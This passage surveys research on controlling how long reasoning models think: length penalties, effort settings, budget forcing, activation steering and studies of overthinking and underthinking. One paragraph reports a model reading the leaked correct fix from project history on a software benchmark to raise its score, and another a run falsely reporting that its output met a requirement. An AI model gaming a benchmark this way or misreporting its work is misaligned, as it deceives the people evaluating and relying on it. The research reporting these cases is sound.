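Penalizing length equally on every question might cut useful reasoning on hard problems. One remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty and adjust the penalty accordingly. DAST, in the table above, accounts for difficulty when it ranks a model's sampled responses, then trains the model to prefer the better-ranked ones. It saved more tokens than the direct penalty, but on the larger model it lost 3.2 points of accuracy.

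A more recent attempt comes from Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*. They blame wasteful reasoning on rewards that pay in full for correctness and ignore the cost of producing the text. To estimate difficulty, they had a strong model answer each question and measured how much it wrote, adding a little if it got the answer wrong. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.2, and both then pay a penalty of

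min(0.5, n/9000) · (difficulty + 0.8)

where n is the number of tokens and difficulty runs from 0.2 to 1.8.

As printed, the formula penalizes long correct answers more on hard questions than on easy ones, although its stated aim is to compress reasoning on simple tasks and protect it on complex ones. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.67 on the easiest questions and 0.13 on the hardest. On the hardest questions, a correct answer of more than 4,500 tokens scores −0.3, which is worse than a wrong answer of 200 tokens. But Wan and colleagues report much shorter responses with no loss of accuracy, so the formula may not match the code they ran. The difficulty estimate also assumes that a model writes more when a question is harder, so if the strong model gives a long answer to an easy question, the training treats that question as hard.

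### Learning whether to reason at all

All of these methods shorten the reasoning trace, but AdaptThink lets the model skip it. Zhang and colleagues began by forcing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to leave its trace empty and go straight to the solution. On competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, skipping the trace made little difference to accuracy at levels 1 to 3 and helped slightly at level 1. The trace improved accuracy notably only on the harder problems.

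They then trained models to choose, using a bonus, δ, for leaving the trace empty. For a given question, training favours skipping when

accuracy without the trace + δ > accuracy with the trace

and when the left-hand side also exceeds the original model's accuracy. The bonus is a price for starting to reason, much like an entrance fee, and it doesn't rise with the length of the trace. With δ at 0.05, a trace has to add at least five percentage points to the chance of success to be worth writing.

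The original models never skipped the reasoning trace, so training had no skipped traces to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the training attempts to start with an empty trace and the other half with a common opening word such as "Alright". The trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped the trace on 99.6% of the primary-school problems, 76.6% of the competition problems and 6.3% of the AIME problems.

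The smaller model skipped much more often on AIME, 40.4% of the time. It might have learned to skip reasoning on problems it would fail either way, since the bonus for skipping is then the only reward available. That would be the fourth signature, quitting when the expected return doesn't justify the effort, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They did vary the size of the bonus on the smaller model, which gives something close to a demand curve for reasoning.

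| Bonus δ | AIME problems answered without a trace | Change in length, three tests | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | −32.8% | +5.5 |
| 0.02 | 21.3% | −38.6% | +2.9 |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | −53.0% | +2.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | −64.5% | −0.5 |

The model reasons less as the bonus for skipping reasoning rises. In the first row, training with no bonus raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Adding the bonus of 0.05 made that gain about three points smaller. The claim that AdaptThink makes models both faster and more accurate is true relative to the original model, which had not had this extra training.

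Rewarding a model for leaving its trace empty can also move some reasoning into the solution. On problems where the trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped its trace, 4.2% of its solutions contained words like "wait" or "alternatively", compared with 0.9% when Zhang and colleagues forced the original model to skip. The effect is small here, but it shows why counting only the tokens in the trace could miss some of the reasoning.

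### Rational metareasoning as a reward

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward most closely connected to the theory of human effort. The reward is based on the value of computation. It increases with the log-probability of the correct answer and subtracts a penalty for each token. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80% adds ln 4, or about 1.39, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.10. On an easy question, a reasoning trace can therefore add little to the reward, and the token penalty soon exceeds that gain.

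Instead of using GRPO, De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four traces for each question, then trained the original model to imitate those that scored above the question's average. They repeated this cycle five times. For comparison, they used STaR, a similar procedure that keeps any trace leading to a correct answer. The training questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

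| Model | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, metareasoning reward | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, metareasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 223 | 171 | 47.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 215 | 146 | 61.9% | 63.5% |

The smaller model wrote 23% less and the larger model 32% less. The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, so both models seem to have done about as well.

The models may have learned to write less on every question. To check, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that a model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace from those it couldn't. Models trained by either method wrote less on the easy questions, but the gap was wider with the metareasoning reward, reaching about 50% on the smaller model. The traces were only a few hundred tokens long and the models were not reasoning models in the modern sense, so we can't tell from these results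 how the reward would perform on traces of 20,000 tokens.

The reward also differs from the theory in how it measures the benefit of thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the reward of the resulting decision, so if a right answer is worth V, thinking that raises the chance of success from p to q is worth V · (q − p). De Sabbata and colleagues replaced this with ln q − ln p, which does not include V. From this reward, their models could learn how much a trace helps and how much computation it takes, but not how much the answer is worth.

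### What these rewards leave out

The other rewards for a correct answer also don't depend on how much the question matters, though some vary with the length or quality of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 1 for any correct maths answer. L1 and AdaptThink also start from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Wan and colleagues use 1 and −0.2 before applying the penalty. Two papers from May 2026 use similar rewards. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* scores accuracy as 0 or 1 and adds rewards for format and individual steps, and *Knowledge-to-Verification* gives a fixed amount for any correct answer and adds more for format and good reasoning.

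Training that gives every solved problem the same reward never varies the stakes, so it doesn't directly teach the model the second signature, which is thinking more when a correct answer is worth more. This is an inference from a handful of published training recipes, not an experimental result. Those recipes don't include the ones behind the leading commercial models of 2026, which may use different rewards.

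Varying the reward for correct answers would not by itself teach a model to adjust its reasoning length. Suppose a developer gave a reward of 10 for correct answers to some questions and 1 for others, with no penalty on tokens. Standard GRPO would cancel the difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With 4 correct answers out of 16 and a reward of 10, the mean would be 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.3, so each correct answer would get an advantage of 1.73, the same as with a reward of 1. Even without that division, a model with no token penalty should use any token that helps, whatever the reward. The size of the reward affects the best length only when tokens are penalized, and the model can learn to respond to it only if something in the question indicates how large it is.

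A model could still learn indirectly to respond to stakes. Its original training text includes much writing by people who took more care when more depended on the result. Many developers also train on human or automated judgements of quality, which may reward care more in an answer to a medical question than in an answer to a riddle. For DeepSeek's R1, the influence of these judgements was probably weak, because they entered only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, and helpfulness was judged on the final summary, not the trace. If a model writes more when a user says a question is important, imitation of human writing is a more likely explanation than the rewards described here.

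## What controls reasoning length once training is over?

A trained model has a learned policy for how much to reason, but the people who run it can still change how long it reasons. They can set a thinking budget, which is a hard limit on reasoning tokens. They can also choose an effort setting such as low or high, which works only if the model learned in training what the label means. Unless the budget runs out first, the trace ends when the model produces the closing marker. A short trace is good evidence about the model's own policy only if the model ended it, and even then the effort setting may have influenced when it stopped.

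### Caps and forced extensions

Software can enforce a thinking budget even if the model doesn't stop reasoning by itself. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains how this works in Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA. Near the limit, the software prompts the model to finish its trace. If the closing marker still hasn't appeared, the software inserts it, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. In Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, the budget can be set to zero by having the software supply an empty trace, as in the AdaptThink experiments.

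Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025 with a model called s1, can shorten or lengthen a reasoning trace. According to *VERS* (2026), the software either ends the thinking early or appends the word "Wait". The model then continues as if it had written the word itself, which often leads it to recheck its work.

Both methods impose the reasoning length, so they suit the measurement of τ described earlier but can't show what length the model would have produced without them.

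A token budget sets only an upper limit on reasoning length, so a model with 30,000 tokens available may stop after 2,000. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that used budgets to test whether longer reasoning makes models less biased. The experimenters counted the tokens each model used instead of relying on the requested budget, because the budget controlled length less directly than the interface suggested.

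### From token budgets to effort settings

Commercial developers have been moving away from asking users to set a token budget for reasoning. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found this change in Anthropic's Claude models while collecting data for *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts a fixed token budget but rejects effort settings and adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides whether to reason about a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 accept both, and on Claude Opus 5 adaptive thinking is on by default.

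Models can differ greatly in how often they reason under a token budget and under adaptive thinking. Won and colleagues gave each model 18 dilemmas with no right answer, 40 times each, and asked for a one-letter answer. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Haiku 4.5 reasoned in all 720 trials. With adaptive thinking at maximum effort, Sonnet 5 reasoned in 598 and Opus 4.8 in 127.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also have five or six effort settings, depending on the model. In agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions using tools, effort settings can affect how much the model plans and how many tools it calls, as well as the trace, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

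Raschka describes two ways to teach a model what an effort label means. Developers can show it examples of short reasoning traces labeled "low" and long ones labeled "high", or they can put the label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and change the length penalty to match. Thinking Machines Lab used the second method for its open model Inkling, which takes an effort level between 0 and 1. Lower levels had a larger penalty per token, though the company hasn't published the formula.

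In the budget formula, this is equivalent to stating λ in the prompt. Halving λ has the same effect on the best budget as doubling V, so a model that responds correctly to Inkling's setting adjusts its budget as an agent should when the stakes rise. But the model has learned to respond to a number, and it may not respond the same way to a sentence explaining that the answer matters.

Other developers use different methods. DeepSeek trained separate specialists, each with its own length penalty and maximum context, then combined them into V4. Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that exceed a token budget specific to each problem. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its method for GPT-5.6. A "high" setting therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model, so comparing settings within a model makes more sense than comparing them across models.

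### What higher effort changes

Sun and colleagues made that comparison for eight models on four benchmarks. They gave the models ten attempts at each of 30 AIME problems and four at each of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. On the two agentic benchmarks, they allowed one attempt at each of the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 44 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives accuracy for four of the models at the low setting and at the highest setting tested. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a version they corrected to stop models from finding the answers.

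| Model | AIME, low → highest | Terminal-Bench, low → highest | Corrected SWE-Bench Pro, low → highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |

Higher effort usually helps on average, but a model may fail tasks it solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from its second-highest setting to its highest on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. All eight models tested lost at least one solved task between their lowest and highest settings.

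Those tasks may have been lost to chance variation between runs, so the results don't show that extra reasoning made them harder. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve it at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this with data from DeepSWE, another software benchmark, which had four attempts per task at each setting. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when effort went from high to extra high, but they report that such reversals happen at rates comparable to chance.

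The extra cost of higher effort is better established. On Terminal-Bench tasks that a model solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost per solved task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from additional calls to the model, which rose from an average of 14.7 to 28.4, with each call processing everything that came before. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On one set of tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

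Some of the extra steps are checks. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label what the models did at each step, including when Sonnet 5 was the model under study. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings, its verification steps rose from 6.6 per task at the lowest setting to 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both settings, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Checks can also miss the relevant fault. In one DNA-design task, Sol's highest-effort run wrongly reported that its output met a numerical requirement, while its low-effort run passed.

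Models also look for existing answers more often at higher effort. The original SWE-Bench Pro left the correct fix in the project's history for some tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. With the history removed and internet access restricted, it scored 59.1% at both settings, so its apparent gain from higher effort may have come mostly from finding the answer. Inkling and several other models still improved with effort on the corrected version, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

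Sun and colleagues also asked models to read a task's description and pick the lowest effort setting that would solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest if the first attempt failed a test. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and the method needs an external test of whether the first attempt worked.

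A token price should change length proportionally less on easy problems than on hard ones. In the earlier worked example, cutting λ to a tenth raises the best budget from 3,000 to 5,300 tokens when τ is 1, and from 6,900 to 18,400 when τ is 5. Sun and colleagues think the settings behave more like a fixed multiplier on computation, because costs rise so much on tasks that low effort already solves. But their cost comparison includes only tasks the model solved at every setting, so it can't show whether costs grew by a larger factor on harder tasks.

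*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports a much weaker effect. In two models, traces on arithmetic problems were almost the same length at low and high effort. Traces on logic problems, which were already longer, changed more in absolute terms, but the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. The paper interprets the setting as an upper limit that easy problems never reach, although a penalty on each token could also leave traces on easy problems nearly unchanged. The results may differ from those of Sun and colleagues because of the models or the tasks, since an agent can keep finding things to check in a software project but not in a sum.

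Extra effort seems most useful on hard problems. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 160 questions at low and high effort. High effort raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of questions people found hardest, but brought no detectable gain on the easiest third. The effort setting made little difference to how well the model's reasoning length matched human response times.

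The effort setting can also change whether a model reasons at all. In July 2026, Won and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 dilemmas in English, again 40 times each, at each of five effort settings. Out of 720 responses per setting, it reasoned in none at low or medium effort, 24 at high, 81 at extra high and 157 at maximum. The extra reasoning did not make its choices noticeably more or less consistent.

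That result comes from one model and one prompt wording, with replies limited to a single letter. With Korean prompts and adaptive thinking explicitly switched on, the same model reasoned 492 out of 720 times, about three times as often as at maximum effort in the English test. Won and colleagues can't tell whether the language or the explicit switch caused the increase. The questions also had no right answer, so the model may have lost very little by skipping reasoning on most of them.

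### Predicting length before the trace begins

A model's reasoning length can change even when its settings stay the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared reasoning traces for problems presented alone with traces for problems that came with a long input. With the long input, the part of the trace up to the first candidate answer was 12.4% shorter, and the part after it, where the model rechecks its answer, was 36.1% shorter. In principle, a model could determine how much to recheck only once it has an answer, or it could set a rough length from the start.

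Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*) looked for a planned length in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the marker that opens the trace, when the model had read the question but written nothing. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the length of the trace.

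The questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels, with a tenth held back for testing. In one model, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84, so the probe accounted for roughly 70% of the variation. Correlations exceeded 0.8 across several models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and later layers gave better predictions.

Sheng and colleagues interpret this as planning. But the probe could also succeed if the activations only recorded the type of question, since some types reliably need longer solutions. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) supports this more cautious reading. Activations at the start of a trace predicted total length poorly on most of its tasks, including one where length depended on the path between two points in a network and the input size gave no clue. They predicted length well on two tasks where it depended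 on the size of the input, which is easy to detect. Models may therefore have a good early estimate only when the question makes the length fairly obvious.

### Shifting length from inside

A probe shows that information about length is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Sheng and colleagues changed the activations directly, a technique called activation steering. The procedure has three steps.

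1. Average the activations for questions at each level of difficulty.
2. Subtract the average for level 1 from the averages for levels 2 to 5. This gives four vectors, each of which points from easy questions towards harder ones.
3. Average the four vectors, multiply the result by a chosen strength, and add it to the activations while the model works.

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical), and they grew longer with difficulty. Some of that similarity may come from the method, because all four subtract the same average. The steering results are stronger evidence, because negative strengths shortened the trace and positive ones lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length.

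Accuracy generally fell when steering shortened the trace. With moderate positive steering, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50.4% to 55.0% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.3% to 67.1% in a 14-billion-parameter one. Gains were smaller elsewhere, and the average improvement over three mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Stronger steering didn't improve performance further and sometimes reduced it. The experiments mainly used models built on Qwen, so other families may behave differently.

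The direction seems to affect reasoning length largely by changing the probability of the closing marker. Positive steering made the marker less likely and negative steering made it more likely. Steering affected the marker much more than it affected randomly chosen tokens.

Later work confirms that researchers can steer length, but also shows that longer output doesn't always contain more reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) moved activations towards or away from the region associated with finishing. At low strengths, this shortened or lengthened traces while changing accuracy by only about 1%. At high strengths, the model increasingly fell into loops, so the extra length no longer came from useful computation. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) leaves failed traces out of its length measurements and counts them separately, because steering towards wordiness can cause more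 failures and the failed traces can be unusually long.

Starting to reason may have its own internal trigger. He, Xiong and colleagues (*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step working, then turned up one or a few of them at the first token only. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model told to answer directly, this raised accuracy on primary-school word problems from 24.5% to 73.3% and the average response length from 17 to 83 tokens. Asking for step-by-step working gave 79.3% accuracy but an average of 234 tokens. On GPQA, the same intervention lengthened responses from 2 to 43 tokens without improving accuracy.

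A model's other decisions can affect reasoning length. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could often predict whether it would call a tool. Steering that early signal also changed the length of the trace. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that ordinary language models already contain directions for behaviours such as backtracking, and that reasoning training teaches models when to use them. A single direction for length probably draws on several of these behaviours.

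### A control for length or a control for effort?

Sheng and colleagues built their direction by comparing hard questions with easy ones, so it may represent how hard the question seems. If so, increasing it would raise the model's estimate of τ in the budget formula. A separate control for effort would change λ, the penalty per token, or V, the value of a right answer, without changing the estimate of difficulty. Any of these changes could make a trace longer, as could a direction that only suppresses the closing marker.

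The explanations make different predictions for very hard problems. Lowering λ never reduces the best budget, but raising τ eventually does, as in the worked example. If the direction represents difficulty, steering far enough along it should make a model stop reasoning sooner, but only if the model already stops early on problems it represents as too hard. Many reasoning models were trained without a token penalty and may never stop early for this reason.

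A better test would be to let a model choose between an easy task and a hard one with the same reward. If steering lowers the model's internal penalty on reasoning, the model should choose the hard task more often. If steering instead raises its estimate of how hard the tasks are, it should choose the hard task less often. Suppressing the closing marker should not affect the choice, provided the model chooses before it starts reasoning.

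Researchers could also look for an effort direction while keeping difficulty fixed, by giving a model the same question with low and high stakes and comparing the activations. Comparing low and high effort settings would be less informative, because a model trained to follow those settings must represent them somehow. If a direction responded to stakes in a model without that training, and also changed which tasks the model chose, it would be much better evidence of an effort cost than a direction that only changes length.

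## Where do models reason too much, and where too little?

Let p(t) be the chance that a model answers correctly if it has to stop after t tokens. A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after p has stopped rising. It underthinks when it stops, or drops a promising line of reasoning, although more work would still have raised p. In the earlier worked example, p(t) was 1 − exp(−t/τ), which always rises, so extra tokens might not be worth generating but could never make the answer less likely to be correct. In real traces p can fall, because a model can find the right answer, keep reasoning and end up with a wrong one.

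Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking as reasoning that continues after its marginal return falls below a threshold, ε. This is the stopping condition from the budget formula, with ε in place of λ/V. By this definition, whether a trace is too long depends partly on how much the answer matters. Reasoning further to go from 98% to 99% certainty is wasteful for a riddle but probably worthwhile for a bridge design. Most studies avoid having to judge how much the answer matters by counting only the tokens that bring no gain at all.

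### Easy questions

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published by Chen and colleagues at the end of 2024, is the best-known early demonstration of overthinking. They gave trivial sums to the first generation of reasoning models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview solved 2 + 3 and then solved it again by other routes, giving 13 solutions in one response. The researchers measured how far into a response the first correct answer appeared, and treated everything after it as overthinking.

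Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues later ran a broader comparison of 14 models on questions that a bright middle-school student could answer. Reasoning made the models five to twenty times slower on these. On the simple reasoning tasks, it mostly helped models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models gained almost nothing. They also made the questions progressively harder. The table gives some of the results for the largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

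| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Words without reasoning | Words with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| GSM8K word problems | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is valuable only on tasks of middling difficulty, because it is wasted on trivial tasks and fails on very hard ones. The table supports the claim about trivial tasks but doesn't really support the one about very hard tasks, since the gain from reasoning on date questions grows from about 4 points at level 1 to 20 at level 3 and 37 at level 5. On the hardest questions, accuracy with reasoning falls while the traces keep getting longer, but the model would do far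 worse without reasoning.

They also estimate that about 80% of the extra text on GSM8K brings no measurable gain. The model already answers three-quarters of those questions correctly without reasoning, so most of the extra text turns out to be unnecessary. But unless the model can predict which questions it would get wrong without reasoning, it has to produce some of that unnecessary text to catch its mistakes.

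### Correct answers found and then lost

Unnecessary reasoning costs money, but it would be a more serious problem if it also made answers less accurate. To find out whether it does, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the point in each reasoning trace where the right answer first became available.

1. The model writes its full trace, and software splits it into steps at the line breaks.
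2. The software goes back and cuts the trace off after each step in turn, starting with no steps at all.
3. At each cut, it adds a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer, followed by the start of an answer box. The model has to fill in the box.
4. A second model extracts the answer, and the software compares it with the correct one.

Suppose a model could have answered correctly if its reasoning had been cut off at some point. If its final answer is also correct, the steps after that point were merely verbose. If its final answer is wrong, Caldarella and colleagues call it harmful overthinking. They mainly studied models that reason about images and diagrams, but also tested two models on text alone.

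| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct step | Steps in full trace | Steps to first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

The 91.7% is an upper bound on the AIME accuracy Qwen3 could reach by stopping at the right step. Finding the first correct step requires the answer key, which isn't available to a stopping rule in practice. The procedure also gives the model hundreds of chances to be right. On a GPQA question, which has four options, even five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time.

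Luck explains much less on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but the samples may be small. Every Qwen3 percentage is a multiple of 1/12 and every InternS1 percentage is a multiple of 1/18, so the results may rest on as few as 12 attempts for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. If so, Qwen3 lost a correct answer four times.

Caldarella and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the worry about luck. If random guessing caused the losses, they should be more common on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. Among solved samples in the image tests, the researchers found the reverse, with losses in about 11% for multiple choice and 24% for open answers. The open questions may also have been harder, which would push the figures in the same direction. The losses also appear across all five image models and all six image tests. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, between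 3.9% and 7.8% of traces reached the right answer but finished on a wrong one.

Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct point in each trace with its ending. It attributed most of these losses to misread images or faulty logic, and few to arithmetic slips. In one example, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation was that herring would increase.

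Stopping the reasoning early saves steps but can lower accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues tried ending the trace once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of traces that lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Waiting for only two lowered accuracy further, to 63.2%. So models must often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one and later switch back, and an early stop ends some traces before they switch back. On these figures, the later reasoning corrects slightly more answers than it spoils.

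### Long traces that go nowhere

Some of the longest traces never reach a right answer. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 200 questions in mathematics, science and programming, counting every output token, including the final answer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right. The largest model in the same family, with 397 billion parameters, averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right.

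The sizes in between mostly fit the same pattern. A 35-billion-parameter version used 43,400 tokens and scored 46.0%, while a 122-billion-parameter version used 23,600 and scored 53.5%, so as models get larger, token use seems to stop falling before accuracy stops rising. Most of the small model's tokens went to mathematics questions, where it averaged about 200,000 tokens per question and got 9% right.

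A model that writes the length of a novel on each problem probably spends only part of that text exploring ideas. Some of the rest may be repetition, because Du and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, a setting known to trap some reasoning models in loops. They also chose questions on which models differed widely in token use, which makes the gaps larger than they would be on a random sample. At the prices they list, the small model's whole run still cost less than the large model's, at $3.50 compared with $12.30, or about 8 cents per correct answer compared with 9.

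Models of similar accuracy also differ widely in how many tokens they use. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 82.0% with about 3,200 tokens per question, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort scored 82.5% with 83,600. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.0% with 7,500 tokens, while the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 84.5% with 28,600. A model that reasons more efficiently than Opus 4.6 would therefore need very few of those additional 21,000 or so tokens to get these questions right.

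Unanswerable questions are a cleaner test, because a model only needs to reason long enough to notice the problem. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan and colleagues removed a necessary piece of information from mathematics questions. Ordinary language models tended to point out quickly that something was missing. Reasoning models wrote much longer responses than they had to the complete questions, and were worse than ordinary models at declining to answer. Many noted early in the trace that information might be missing, but then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

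More reasoning can also steadily lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) presents tasks where this happens. One asks how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but includes an irrelevant probability about their varieties. Claude models were more often distracted by this number when they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted but more likely to treat a question as a famous puzzle it resembled. Another task asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, the models shifted away from hours of study, the sensible predictor, towards features that mattered less.

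Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the effect, so the results don't measure how common it is. They do show that p(t) can fall as t increases over many questions, which is a stronger result than a few traces where the reasoning went wrong. If each extra paragraph gives a model another chance to find significance in an irrelevant detail, the model would do better to stop early even if extra tokens took no compute.

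### Promising lines that models abandon

Models can also think too little in the middle of a very long trace. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, published in January 2025 by a group that overlaps heavily with Chen's, made this the standard meaning of underthinking in reasoning models. On average, the models they studied used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched approach 418% more often. (Part of the extra length may have a duller cause, the bias in GRPO towards long wrong answers described earlier, and harder problems produce both long traces and wrong answers.)

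Wang and colleagues first divided responses into separate thoughts. They read QwQ's responses and collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters find these phrases in each response and judge which marked a real change. One QwQ response to a competition problem contained 25 thoughts. The first correctly recognised the two equations as ellipses, which could have led to a solution, but QwQ dropped this approach after 411 tokens, wrote another 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

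Two other reasoning models, given the correct answer, assessed whether each thought could lead to it. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top confidence score. By this measure, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

That figure is weaker evidence of models abandoning good ideas than it appears. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 90 thoughts whose correctness they knew, and it marked about 18% of the incorrect ones as correct. If those errors are independent, a wrong answer made up of six incorrect thoughts would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one marked as correct. Many wrong answers contain far more than six thoughts, so the method could have produced the reported figure even if no model ever abandoned a good idea.

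An intervention gives better evidence. If abandoning good ideas causes failures, making models stick with their ideas should prevent some failures. For the first 600 tokens of each new thought, Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words that signal a switch of approach, enough to cut the odds of choosing one by a factor of about 20. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although its switching words fell from 13.8 per response to 5.7. Most of R1's changes of approach apparently neither helped nor hurt much. Telling R1 to finish every idea it started didn't help. Its accuracy was then 72.4%, slightly below the original 73.8%.

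Penalizing every change of approach also discourages a model from leaving a bad idea, so later methods try to be selective. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) waits for the model to change approach, then has a separate model grade the abandoned thought. If the grade is high enough, SmartSwitch rewinds to the point before the switch, inserts a sentence saying that the idea seems promising, and lets the model continue from there.

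The reported gains are large, including a rise from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they deserve caution. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 responses per question, yet all ten of the AIME scores with SmartSwitch are exact multiples of one-thirtieth. A single run through 30 problems would produce that pattern, and averages of 32 runs would be very unlikely to. On a single run, a gain of 11 points is about three problems. The grader also adds outside knowledge of which ideas are good, so a gain wouldn't show that the model lacked only persistence.

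More recently, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, trained the model to make this judgement itself. They found where it changed approach by looking at its wording and at moments when it became unusually uncertain about its next token. They then made the model continue the thought that came just before each change until it reached an answer, while almost entirely preventing it from using words that signal a switch. If the answer was right, the thought was promising, and they trained the model to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written.

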